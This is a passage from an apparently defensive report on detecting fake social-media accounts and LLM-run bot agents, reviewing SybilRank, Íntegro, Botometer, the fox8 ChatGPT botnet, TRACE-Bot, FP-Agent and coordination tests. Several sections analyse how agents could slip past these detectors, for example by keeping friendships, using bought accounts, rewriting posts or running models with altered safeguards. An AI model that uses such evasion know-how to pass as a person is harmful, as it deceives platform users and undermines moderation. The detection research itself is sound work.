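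SybilRank's 43% is far below its nearly perfect result of 2011. Boshmaf and colleagues explain that the first trial had removed friendships from accounts with more than 800 friends and had included many dormant accounts, whereas theirs covered only active ones. Higher up SybilRank's list, they found groups of fakes in large communities of real users. These fakes resembled successful socialbots. Some had more than 300 friends, and one had 539, while the average user had 254. SybilRank had ranked them as ordinary people, but Íntegro placed them much lower because the classifier identified most of their victims.

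Íntegro has two limits that matter for agents. It works only where both sides agree to a connection, so it can't be used on follower networks like Twitter. It also ignored anyone who had joined in the previous 30 days, because new users have few friends and would look fake. Staff checked 100 of these new accounts and found six fakes. The most successful fake had made 103 real friends within a month, more than three times as many as the average bot in the 2011 trial made in eight weeks.

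### What the fakes on Renren had in common

A dense cluster of fakes, like the one in the worked example, may be unusual in practice. In a longer version of their Renren study, published in 2014, Yang and colleagues examined about 660,000 Sybils that the Chinese network had banned. Either 70% or 80% of them (the paper gives both figures) had no connection to any other Sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 connections among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. In every group, the Sybils had more connections to real users than to each other.

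Even the connections between fakes seem to have been mostly accidental. They appeared at random points among the accounts' other connections, but should have come first if operators had used them to make the accounts look established. The software sold for running such accounts looked for popular users to befriend, and it sometimes chose a successful fake by mistake because those were popular too.

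The seven-account example shows why lone fakes are a problem for SybilRank. If we remove Y and Z and X befriends B, C and D, then X has the same three friends as A, the account that staff checked by hand. After two rounds X and A hold equal trust, and they finish with the same score. A method based only on the pattern of connections could tell them apart only by using the fact that A is the trusted account.

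Cao and colleagues knew of the Renren result but said Tuenti was different. People could join Tuenti only by invitation, so each fake had at least one connection, to whoever invited it, and the fakes there did link to one another. Both findings can be true, so a platform should find out how its own fakes are connected before relying on a ranking like SybilRank's.

### Requests, refusals and triangles

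Yang and colleagues had more success with simple counts from Renren's logs, which they first compared for 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 normal users.

Sybils sent friend requests much faster than normal users. A limit of 40 an hour would have caught about 70% of them without flagging any normal user in the sample. Recipients also refused their requests far more often, as the earlier acceptance rates showed. And the people they befriended were seldom friends with each other. The clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a user's friends who are also friends with each other, averaged 0.0386 for normal users and 0.0006 for Sybils. This means that of the 1,225 possible pairs among a user's first fifty friends, about 47 were friends if the user was normal and fewer than one if the user was a Sybil.

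The team combined the three measures into one rule. It flagged an account that sent more than 20 requests in the chosen interval, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had a clustering coefficient below 0.01. The rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users, about as good as a more complicated machine-learning model. Renren began using a version with self-adjusting limits in August 2010 and banned nearly 100,000 accounts with it in six months.

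The method probably works less well than these results suggest, for two reasons. Renren had already caught the 1,000 Sybils by other means, some of which looked for bursts of friend requests, so the sample may have lacked less conspicuous Sybils. The researchers also estimated errors in live use from complaints, which came to about 1.5% of bans, and nearly half of the complaints came from Sybils trying to recover their accounts. They treat 1.5% as the highest possible error rate, but it leaves out people who lost an account and never complained.

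The Facebook bots of 2011 would have been harder to detect this way. They sent 25 requests a day, far below 40 an hour. Recipients accepted about a third of their requests over the whole trial, below Renren's limit of half, but accepted 55% in the last six weeks. Befriending friends of friends also creates the triangles that raise a clustering coefficient. A scripted bot that chose its targets sensibly could therefore weaken two of the three signals without writing anything.

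Unlike Íntegro, request counts can work on new accounts, and Facebook has developed this approach further. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a detector for accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 requests. It looks at whom a new account sends requests to and how those people respond, giving more weight to responses from people who usually treat fakes and real users differently. An acceptance from someone who accepts everyone is almost no evidence, but a refusal from someone who normally refuses only fakes is strong evidence that the account is fake. In tests on Facebook's network, SybilEdge gave a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real user well over 90% of the time, even when the accounts had sent only a few requests.

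### When the account can hold a conversation

Stein and colleagues advise defenders to choose the features that are hardest for an attacker to change, and that criterion is also a good way to judge how LLM agents affect these signals. No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of SybilRank, Íntegro, SybilEdge or the Renren rule on friend requests sent by agents, so the judgements below are inferences from how the methods work.

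SybilRank scores accounts by their position in the network, so it would give a fluent agent and a Markov generator the same score if they had the same friends. But Cao and colleagues expected cheap fake accounts to have few real friends because making and keeping friends takes effort. A language model can now do much of that work for around a third of a cent per account per day. Conversation may not raise the acceptance rate of requests to strangers by much, but it could help more when agents send requests to people they have already talked to in a shared group.

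An agent may also be better at keeping its friends. Yang and colleagues noticed that some Renren users accepted a Sybil and later ended the friendship, which lowered the Sybil's acceptance rate and helped the detector. A person is less likely to remove someone who answers messages pleasantly. If users often keep agents as friends for this reason, agents would gradually build up attack edges that scripted bots would lose. Each of these edges also passes trust to any other fakes connected to the agent.

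Íntegro has a different weakness. Its classifier was trained on people who accepted scripted bots, many of whom probably accept almost anyone. If agents win over more careful people, those new victims will look like people who refuse strangers, so their connections will keep their full weight. Suppose the three fakes in the example had each persuaded a different person, B, C or D, none of whom the classifier flags. Íntegro would then give the same result as SybilRank, 3.5 for every fake and 4.5 for the lowest real account, the narrowest gap so far. Boshmaf and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier regularly. That should help, but the platform must already have identified enough agents by other means, such as decoy profiles.

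Request frequency should remain most useful against large campaigns, because an operator who wants thousands of contacts still has to send many more requests than that, however charming the agents are. Facebook told The Register in 2011 that it also limits the rate of activity, which caps the damage any single account can do. Neither measure helps much against a patient agent with only a few targets.

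A low acceptance rate and a low clustering coefficient should remain useful signs of a fake in an account's first days, before it shares any mutual friends with the people it contacts. Both depend on how real people behave, so an operator can't simply reprogram them. By contrast, 80% of the Sybils in the Renren sample accepted every request they received, which an agent could easily stop doing.

Bought accounts could weaken all of these signals. An old account comes with friends who may know each other, and if a real person once ran it, that person sent requests mostly to acquaintances. IntelEye's agents started from bought accounts, but nobody has published what their connections looked like. Hijacked accounts are even harder to detect, and the Íntegro paper explicitly leaves them to other tools.

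These signals also flag people who are not fakes. Stein and colleagues described real users, whom they called "creepers", who send friend requests to many strangers. Facebook deleted fake accounts but tried to educate creepers. A recruiter or a local politician could produce similar counts. The counts show that an account approaches people who don't know it, but not whether a script, an agent or a person is sending the requests.

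### Where nobody has to accept

All of these methods depend on spammers having to make friends before doing anything else. They had to on Renren and Facebook because, as Yang and colleagues explained, only friends could post on a user's wall by default. Much of what agents do today doesn't require making friends. IntelEye's agents, for example, commented on other people's posts. TikTok, X and Instagram also recommend posts to people who follow neither the author nor anyone connected to the author.

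Such places have no refusals to count and few attack edges to find. Follower links are a poor substitute, because an operator's other accounts can supply them in bulk. Boshmaf and colleagues also point out that a random walk reaches its final state in far fewer steps in a network of one-way links, so stopping it early no longer separates real accounts from fakes.

Private contact is an exception. On LinkedIn, a user who receives a connection request still has to accept or refuse it. Any service that holds a stranger's first message until the recipient accepts it could keep similar records and apply SybilEdge's method to them. Request data may be most valuable for private contact, since private approaches threaten organisations more than public comments do, but only the platform has that data.

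## Detecting fakes by their text and activity

Most academic bot detectors worked from an account's profile, posting history and writing style, which exist even if the account never sends a friend request.

### How a classifier judges one account

The best-known detector of this kind is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues reported in *BotOrNot* (2016) that it had already served over a million requests. By 2022 it handled about 250,000 a day, according to Yang, Ferrara and Menczer's guide *Botometer 101* (2022).

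To judge an account, Botometer downloaded its 200 most recent tweets and the tweets that mentioned it. It turned this data into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age and the length of its screen name. Others describe the account's friends, the network around it, the timing of its activity, its language (how many verbs, nouns and adjectives it uses) and its emotional tone.

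A learning program built the rules for reading these numbers from labelled examples, which for version 4 included about 37,600 bots and 26,400 people. It looked for combinations of features that separate the two groups and turned them into many rules. An invented example of a rule is that an account less than a month old with more than 50 posts a day resembles a bot. The share of rules that classify a new account as a bot becomes a score between 0 and 1. Version 4 used a separate set of rules for each type of bot and combined their results.

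A Botometer score of 0.7 means that an account looks more like a bot than one with a score of 0.3. Users often misread it as a 70% chance that the account is a bot, so the Botometer team published a second figure that adjusts for how common bots are. In the guide's example, 90% of accounts that score above 0.96 are bots. The guide calls the other 10% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of people who get flagged. The 10% is the share of flagged accounts that belong to people, which can be far higher.

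On its own labelled data, Botometer gave a random bot a higher score than a random person 99% of the time. *Botometer 101* gives several reasons why live results could be worse. The people who labelled the collections used different standards, inactive accounts had little to measure, and the language features were meaningful only for English. New kinds of bot could also differ from the training examples. Nearly half of the training bots came from one collection of spam accounts that linked to pornographic sites, while a collection of political bots contributed 62.

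Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published research had counted as social bots relying on Botometer, and found no social bots among them. Botometer's makers had already accused earlier critics of picking small sets of accounts with unusually many errors. That charge is harder to make against Gallwitz and Kreil, because they checked accounts that the studies themselves had counted as bots.

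### What became of Botometer

Botometer depended on fresh data from Twitter. Popular Science's *Twitter's latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts* reported the company's announcement that it would end free access on 9 February 2023. In June 2024 Botometer's makers released a replacement, Botometer X. According to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from the university's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), it returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The scores come from a lighter model that reads only the profile.

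An account opened since mid-2023 has no stored Botometer score. An older account that has been sold keeps the score from its previous owner, which is a serious problem if agents run on bought accounts, as IntelEye's did. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, a catalogue entry, says users can calculate new scores from data they supply, but they have to get the data first. Botometer is still useful for studying Twitter conversations from before mid-2023, but its stored scores are not evidence of who runs an account today.

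### Spam bots that passed for people

Detecting bots one account at a time was becoming unreliable well before language models. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues studied three groups of newer spam bots on Twitter in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017). The first was a set of almost 1,000 accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. The accounts used stolen photographs and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. The second group promoted a mobile app, and the third advertised products on Amazon.

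The researchers checked years later which of the accounts Twitter had removed. Between 95% and 99.6% of the newer bots were still active, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts. Only 25% of a batch of bought fake followers were still active, and only 1% of a group that posted scam links. Twitter could evidently catch crude bots, but it removed the newer ones about as rarely as it removed genuine accounts.

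Human judges did no better. The team recruited 247 Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site, and at least three of them judged each account. The majority verdict was right for 91% of older spam bots and 92% of genuine accounts, but for only 24% of the newer bots. Among the newer bots, the judges recognised about half of the Amazon advertisers but only 8% of the political accounts.

BotOrNot also did better on the Amazon advertisers, catching 95% of them but only 21% of the political accounts. Another academic classifier caught 41% of the advertisers and 17% of the political accounts. So the common summary that these bots escaped every detector is too strong for the advertisers. They were probably easier to catch because an account has to show its product to sell it, whereas the political accounts only needed to retweet one man now and then.

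Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots by comparing many accounts, and automated methods that did the same performed far better than those that judged each account alone. All three groups of bots used simple or copied material, so an operator didn't need a language model to get past a detector that looks at one account at a time.

### One question that sorts a whole dataset

Cresci and colleagues needed a comparison group of accounts that certainly belonged to people, so they used 3,474 Twitter users who had answered a simple question. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) later found that checking whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake" separates the genuine accounts from the fake ones in the resulting dataset with 98% accuracy. The genuine users came from an earlier project on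 natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake and asked them for details.

With this flaw, a classifier trained on the dataset could score almost perfectly by recognising people who had talked about earthquakes. The flaw doesn't affect the finding that Twitter and human judges missed the political bots, because that finding is about the bots themselves.

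Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts elsewhere, using decision trees with at most four questions in a row on eleven widely used datasets. On seven of the ten datasets with a published best accuracy, the tree came within five percentage points of it. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

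These results could mean that bots are easy to recognise, or only that these datasets are easy to sort. To find out, the researchers left out each dataset in turn, trained a more powerful classifier on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. They averaged the percentage of bots and the percentage of people it identified correctly, a measure called balanced accuracy. The result was between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten datasets, where guessing would give 50%. It was between 77% and 84% on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

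The test was somewhat harsh, because the classifier used only four counts, such as an account's followers and tweets, while Botometer used over 1,000 features. However, it still scored between 71% and 83% with those counts on familiar data. The counts were informative, but most of that information applied only to the datasets it came from.

*Social Bots* (2023) suggests that researchers label a batch of accounts from the setting they are studying and train a classifier on those. The advice is sound, but applying it to LLM agents requires someone to have already found enough of them to label.

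### The botnet that posted its own refusals

Researchers were able to collect the first large set of accounts with model-written posts because the accounts' operator mistakenly let them post ChatGPT's refusals. The standard refusal included the phrase "as an AI language model." Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

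The phrase alone was a poor detector. The researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. By following those links, the researchers found a botnet of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8. The bots promoted cryptocurrency, posted selfies taken from other sites, and replied to one another.

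Most of the giveaway posts (81%) were refusals to write something harmful. Another 12% were replies to requests that the model couldn't carry out, such as reading a particular tweet. These messages suggest that fox8 used ChatGPT mainly to write text. Yang and Menczer suspected that a single program with fixed probabilities controlled what each account did and how often.

The search could find only accounts that had posted the phrase. It returned 9,112 accounts, of which 7,972 were outside the botnet, so all 1,140 botnet members must have posted it. The collection misses any account run by the same operator that never posted the phrase.

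There may have been many. The researchers counted 1,205 giveaway posts in the bots' recent tweets, barely more than one per bot. If slips happen at random and nearly every offender has slipped just once, a much larger number should not have slipped at all. In the simplest model, a Poisson distribution, the average number of slips per account, λ, satisfies

λ / (1 − *e*^−λ) = 1,205 / 1,140,

so λ is about 0.11 and only about 11% of accounts would ever slip. The botnet would then have had more than 10,000 members. That is probably too many, because an average bot had 74 followers and about 14 of them were among the 1,140. If unseen members followed it as often as known ones did, the botnet can't have had more than about 6,200. The Poisson figure would also be lower if the researchers' sample of tweets lacked some of the slips. Even so, the search could easily have missed most of the botnet.

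The search would have missed a more careful operator who read posts before they went out, or who used a model with altered safeguards, as the state-backed campaigns of 2026 reportedly did.

Botometer, which still worked at the time, detected almost none of the 1,140 fox8 accounts. Its training data came from bots that predate ChatGPT, and the fox8 accounts resembled ordinary users when examined individually.

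### Why short posts are hard to classify

A detector can test whether a machine wrote the text instead of judging the account. One of the two main methods is watermarking, in which the model's developer slightly changes how often the model picks certain words, so that anyone who knows the pattern can test for it. This fails if the operator runs a downloaded model and removes the watermark. The other method looks for statistical traces that the developer did not plan. The words in machine-written text tend to be easier for a language model to predict than the words people choose. Some detectors measure this predictability directly, and others learn the difference from examples.

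A short post contains little evidence for either approach to use, because each word adds very little. Suppose a detector scores every word, and machine-written words score higher on average by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If the scores were independent, averaging *n* of them would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √*n*, so the gap between machine and human text would grow to 0.1 × √*n* standard deviations. For a 25-word post, the gap would be 0.5, and the detector would rank a random machine-written post above a random human one 64% of the time. For a 400-word essay, the gap would be 2 and the detector would rank the pair correctly 92% of the time. If a better language model halved the gap per word, the detector would need four times as much text to do equally well.

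Combining an account's posts should help, since sixteen such posts contain as many words as the essay. Yang and Menczer tried this on fox8 with two detectors of the time, GPTZero and OpenAI's own classifier. GPTZero scored nearly all the bots' text close to zero. OpenAI's classifier did the same when the researchers joined each account's tweets into one text, perhaps because unrelated tweets don't read like a document. It worked better when they scored each tweet separately and averaged the scores. Bots averaged 57.7 and people 48.6, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of bots that a detector catches.

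The same threshold failed on ordinary users, flagging 815 of 1,986 random accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the rest had written only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60. Half of the accounts in the laboratory test were bots, but the researchers believed such bots were still rare on Twitter.

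The people in the laboratory test had also written their tweets years before ChatGPT existed, so the test did not include people who write with AI help, whose polished posts would probably have looked machine-written too. Detectors and models have both changed since 2023, so the exact scores are out of date, but a 25-word post still gives a detector little evidence.

### Language models on both sides

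*What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models both for detecting bots and for disguising them. For detection, the researchers described an account's profile, posts and contacts to the model in words and asked whether it was a bot. Without special training, the models did worse than good older detectors. After training on 1,000 labelled accounts, five versions of ChatGPT voting together did better than the best older detector. Their F1 score was 0.915 against 0.891 on TwiBot-20, and 0.792 against 0.726 on the newer TwiBot-22. The paper's headline gain of 9.1% is the relative improvement on TwiBot-22; the absolute gain is 6.6 percentage points.

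Hays and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.86 on TwiBot-20 by checking only whether an account was verified. One line of the profile may therefore have been enough to achieve much of the language model's score on that dataset.

Feng and colleagues also had language models rewrite the posts of bots in TwiBot-20 and change whom the bots followed. The largest drop was in the F1 score of BotRGCN, a detector that relies on the network of contacts, which fell 29.6%, from 0.766 to 0.539. Across all the kinds of edit, BotRGCN lost an average of 7.7% of its accuracy and the ChatGPT group lost 2.3%. A third detector, BotPercent, lost 10.9%, but the paper gives two different starting accuracies for it (75.5% and 84.5%), so its real loss is uncertain.

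Rewriting the posts did little to weaken the ChatGPT detectors and sometimes made the bots slightly easier to catch. The detectors probably relied on account creation dates and follower counts, which the rewriting didn't change and an operator can't easily change.

None of the edited accounts went online. The bots were from 2020 or earlier, and the experiment didn't test whether they could still serve their purpose after the changes. The study is good evidence that older detectors were fragile, but weaker evidence about how well agents evade detection.

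### TRACE-Bot and its test bots

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published TRACE-Bot, a system for detecting accounts that use language models. It processes each account in two channels. One uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to convert the words of the profile into a list of numbers. The other takes a measure of how regular the account's activity is, scores from two AI-text detectors (Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR), and profile figures such as the follower count.

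To measure how regular an account's activity is, TRACE-Bot writes O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, so a few days of activity might read OORPRP. It then compresses the string with an ordinary file-compression program. If a bot repeats the same pattern a hundred times, its string shrinks to almost nothing, while a person's irregular activity shrinks less. A small neural network combines the two channels and gives the probability that the account is a bot.

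Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 bots and the same number of human accounts. BotSim-24 contains 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots from a simulation. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the test accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.5% in BotSim-24. On Fox8-23 it made seven mistakes in 456 accounts and the next best detector made nine, so its lead could disappear with a different sample.

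The researchers also removed parts of the data to see which ones mattered.

| What the detector used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on one dataset and better on the other. That is strange for a detector meant to recognise language models, since a profile shows little about how an account behaves. The likely explanation is how Fox8-23 was built, which looks like the earthquake problem again. Its human accounts come from datasets that Botometer's makers and others collected years before ChatGPT, while its bots are from 2023. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by anything about Twitter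 profiles that changed in between, or by the cryptocurrency slogans in the bots' biographies.

Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test accounts, so they always tested TRACE-Bot on bots from a botnet it had been trained on. Its high accuracy shows that it can find the remaining members of a known group. The paper doesn't report results for training on one dataset and testing on the other, so it doesn't show whether TRACE-Bot can detect a new operator's bots.

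Neither set of test bots closely resembles the agents now in use, since fox8 probably used a language model only to write its text and the BotSim-24 bots never had to survive on a real platform. A bought account would also come with its previous owner's profile, which could mislead the part of TRACE-Bot that contributes most to detection. In BotSim-24, the order of an account's posts, reposts and replies distinguished bots from people hardly better than chance. If real agents behave like the simulated ones, activity patterns within a single account may be of little use for detecting them, though one simulation is weak evidence for that.

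### How agents type, scroll and click

An agent that works through a web browser has to fill in text boxes, scroll and press buttons, and the platform can also log each of these events.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and sent seven browser agents to it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, booking a flight, shopping or taking part in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks.

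The students paused longer and much less evenly between keys than the agents did, and they moved the mouse in continuous curves. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents filled a text box in one step, and those that typed left at most about a hundredth of a second between keys. The agents' pages also scrolled in sudden jumps. A classifier using only behaviour could tell people and all seven agents apart with an F1 score above 0.99. Using details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, gave only 0.82, because some agents had these details in common.

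The near-perfect score held only for tasks that the classifier had been trained on. When it was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Part of that loss may come from mistaking one agent for another, which matters less to a platform than mistaking a person for an agent. Adding the browser details brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. This probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents ran on a few machines and the students used their own, so the classifier could partly rely on recognizing the machine.

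These traces come mainly from the software that connects a model to the browser. In the two open-source agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, the source code sets the pauses between keys. A new model in the same software should therefore leave much the same traces, but an update to the software could change them at once. The study also didn't test agents that were trying to pass for people.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that behaviour can distinguish agents whose network traces look alike. However, it describes Skyvern's mouse use as human-like, whereas *FP-Agent* recorded no continuous mouse movement from any agent. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different versions of Skyvern.

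Disguising a bot can create new traces. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes earlier research in which bots with altered browser details often contradicted themselves. Even with no apparent attempt to hide, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while using a keyboard shortcut from other operating systems.

Existing commercial protection may make little use of such signals. The free version of Cloudflare's bot management, which many websites rely on, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, and that one identifies itself openly. The *FP-Agent* classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with browser details, and about three minutes without them. That is fast enough to act during a visit, though an agent may post a short comment sooner.

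On-page behaviour has a more basic limit as a way to find fake accounts, because it reveals only automation. A person who has an AI assistant post a comment on her own account deceives nobody. Some people also paste prepared text or use dictation and other assistive software, which could look like an agent's typing. A platform can't estimate how often that happens from a sample of 56 students. An agent that reaches the platform without a browser page leaves no mouse or keyboard traces.

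### What survives a change of model

Operators can replace their language model in an afternoon, so it matters which part of their system produces each signal. Most of the entries below are inferences from how the systems work, because no study has run the same fake accounts on different models.

| Signal | What produces it | Does it survive a new model? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals posted by mistake | The model, and an operator who doesn't check | Only if the new model also refuses | Anyone |
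| Statistical traces in the text | The model | Poorly; the detector needs new examples | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Profile details | The operator or a previous owner | Yes | Anyone, in part |
| Posting times | The program that starts the model, or the model itself | Yes, if the program sets them | Researchers in part, the platform fully |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | The browser software | Mostly | The platform |

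Text detectors are the weakest because operators can change models faster than researchers can collect labelled examples. Profile details stay useful longer, but they tend to identify one operator's habits, and the next operator will have different ones. Typing and mouse movement currently distinguish agents from people most clearly, though only the platform can record them.

Posting times need more study. If a program wakes the agent on a timetable, the timetable could stay the same through several changes of model. An agent that decides for itself when to return would be harder to recognise by its posting times. Fox8 suggests that a bot can be hard to recognise from a single account's activity. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were reposts or quotations, a mix that would look normal for any one user. But the mix varied much less among the bots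 than among real people, which became visible only when Yang and Menczer plotted all the accounts at once.

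## Detecting accounts that are run together

Like fox8, many operations stand out only when their accounts are compared. One account that changes its username is unremarkable, but a group of accounts that keeps passing around the same few usernames is unlikely to be doing so by coincidence. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* to explain why they looked for groups whose members behave more alike than independent people would.

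The approach also finds accounts that people run by hand. In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues could look up bot scores for the accounts their method had grouped together. In two, most of these accounts scored like humans. Some may have been bots that the scoring tool missed, but a search for bots alone would have left out most of both groups.

### From a shared trace to a group

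An investigator first guesses what the operator wants, because that determines which kind of activity to compare across accounts. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists several kinds that researchers have used on Twitter: sharing the same link, reposting or replying to the same post, and posting identical or similar text.

For tweets about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues guessed that an operator would give many accounts the same pictures. They ignored accounts with fewer than five picture tweets, which offer too little to compare. They described each picture by its colours, so that a slightly cropped or brightened copy still matched. Then they recorded which accounts had posted which pictures, calculated how similar each pair of accounts was, and kept only the strongest 1% of the links between accounts. Accounts that were still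 connected, directly or through others, formed a group. Finally, the researchers checked the groups by hand and found three, with 315 accounts in total. One group supported the protests and the other two opposed them.

Their other case studies changed the trace and kept the procedure.

| Trace | What linked two accounts | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Having used the same name | 7,879 accounts, including 23 that took over one notorious name within five days |
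| Hashtags | The same sequence of at least five in a day | 1,809 accounts around the 2018 US midterms |
| Reposts | Similarity in the top 0.5% | Groups for and against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation |
| Posting times | Similarity in the top 0.5%, by half-hour periods | Groups promoting cryptocurrencies, and many unrelated spammers |

A fixed cut-off, such as the top 1% most similar pairs, always flags some pairs of accounts, even when nobody is coordinating. The investigator therefore also needs to know how similar independent accounts would be.

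### Three accounts and one measure

Suppose three accounts have each shared five links.

| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

The Jaccard coefficient is the number of links that both accounts have shared, divided by the number that at least one of them has shared. A and B have both shared four links out of six, so they score 4/6 = 0.67. A and C score 1/9 = 0.11, and B and C score 0.

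If 100 links were in circulation and everyone picked five at random, 23% of pairs would share at least one, so the match between A and C could easily be luck. Only about one pair in 158,000 would share four or more. Even so, the match between A and B is not conclusive, because the Hong Kong data covered 2,945 accounts, which make 4.3 million pairs, and about 27 of those would match this closely by luck.

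People also don't pick links at random. If links 2 to 5 were the day's biggest news stories and half of all users shared each one, two independent users would share all four about once in 256 pairs. Two accounts that both share an obscure page are much more suspicious than two that share the front page of a newspaper, so Pacheco and colleagues gave less weight to popular posts when they compared reposts.

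### Digital DNA

TRACE-Bot looks for repetition in one account's string of actions. An older method, digital DNA, compares the strings of different accounts. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) reported that digital DNA did better than the leading detectors of the time. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to the bots that had retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome. Human judges had taken most of these bots for people.

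Three short account histories might read PORRRO, ORRRPO and RPOPRO, where O is an original post, R a repost and P a reply. The longest unbroken sequence that the first two share is ORRR, and the longest that all three share is PO. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) explains how to extend this comparison to a large group. For each number of accounts *k*, the investigator finds the *k* accounts that share the longest sequence and plots its length against *k*. Cresci and colleagues found recurring patterns among the spambots they studied that were missing among real people, so the curve for bots should stay high as *k* grows.

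Digital DNA needs only public timelines. In this form it ignores the wording and exact times of posts, so an operator can't defeat it by having a model rewrite the text. But it depends on the accounts repeating the same order of actions. The Rome bots did so because one program drove them all, but agents that each decide what to do next may not. TRACE-Bot's poor result with the order of actions in BotSim-24 came from judging each account alone, so comparing the bots with one another might work better.

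### What independent accounts would do

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, replaced the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. For two accounts that acted on the same post, link or hashtag, they measured the average gap between one account's action and the other account's next action. They then redrew the timings at random 100 times and counted how often the random gap was at least as short as the real one. This gives a p-value, *p*, the probability of a gap at least this short if the accounts were independent. Each pair gets the score −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. A coordinated group appears as a block of high scores.

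The answer depends heavily on how the redrawing works. Iannucci and colleagues tried four versions on 26 labelled operations and seven kinds of action. The two simplest versions spread actions evenly over a period, so daily routines and reactions to breaking news look like coordination. Under these two, 84% and 81% of the cases had a signal strong enough for fast methods to detect in theory. The share fell to 54% when the test allowed for each account's daily rhythm, and to 36% when it allowed instead for how quickly each item became popular.

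Group size matters too. One of the fast methods should detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* once the group's average score exceeds

√*n* / (*k* − 1).

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1, or a typical p-value of 0.13. A group of 20 needs an average of 5.3, or a typical p-value of about 0.002. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula assumes that all members of the group coordinate equally and that the pairs are independent. But they show why a big, careless botnet can be easier to find than twenty accounts that each behave far more suspiciously.

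Iannucci and colleagues also found that their methods returned a significantly dense cluster in nearly every case, whether or not the cluster was the operation. When they combined all seven kinds of action, typically 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation, depending on the version of the test. A tight cluster on a network diagram is weak evidence of an operation by itself. Their best result for a single kind of action came from reposts of the same post, with a median F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method across all its cases. However, they gave the method the number of accounts to find, which an investigator would not know.

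The simplest versions of the test recovered the operations best, and the researchers regard this as a warning about the data. The comparison accounts had at most 100 posts each, from days when the operation was active, which could make the operation look more unusual than it was. The platform had already caught all 26 operations, so the data leaves out better-hidden ones.

### What only the platform can compare

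A platform can also compare its private data on devices, network addresses and sign-ups. A single match doesn't prove that accounts are run together, since thousands of students can share a university's network address. But accounts that share an address, a device and a registration date, and that all promote the same page, are unlikely to be independent.

Operators know about these signals. Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at African countries that used proxy addresses and clean devices so that its accounts would share little infrastructure. Another Iranian network used separate staff and devices for each of its invented news brands. Meta found both anyway, but it doesn't say which signal revealed either network, so outsiders can't judge how much such precautions help.

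Private data can also reveal accounts that have not done anything yet. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be aged for later use. The accounts had published almost nothing for a text detector to analyze. Operators such as IntelEye buy ready-made accounts, so removing accounts before they are sold would also hurt operators whose agents write perfectly.

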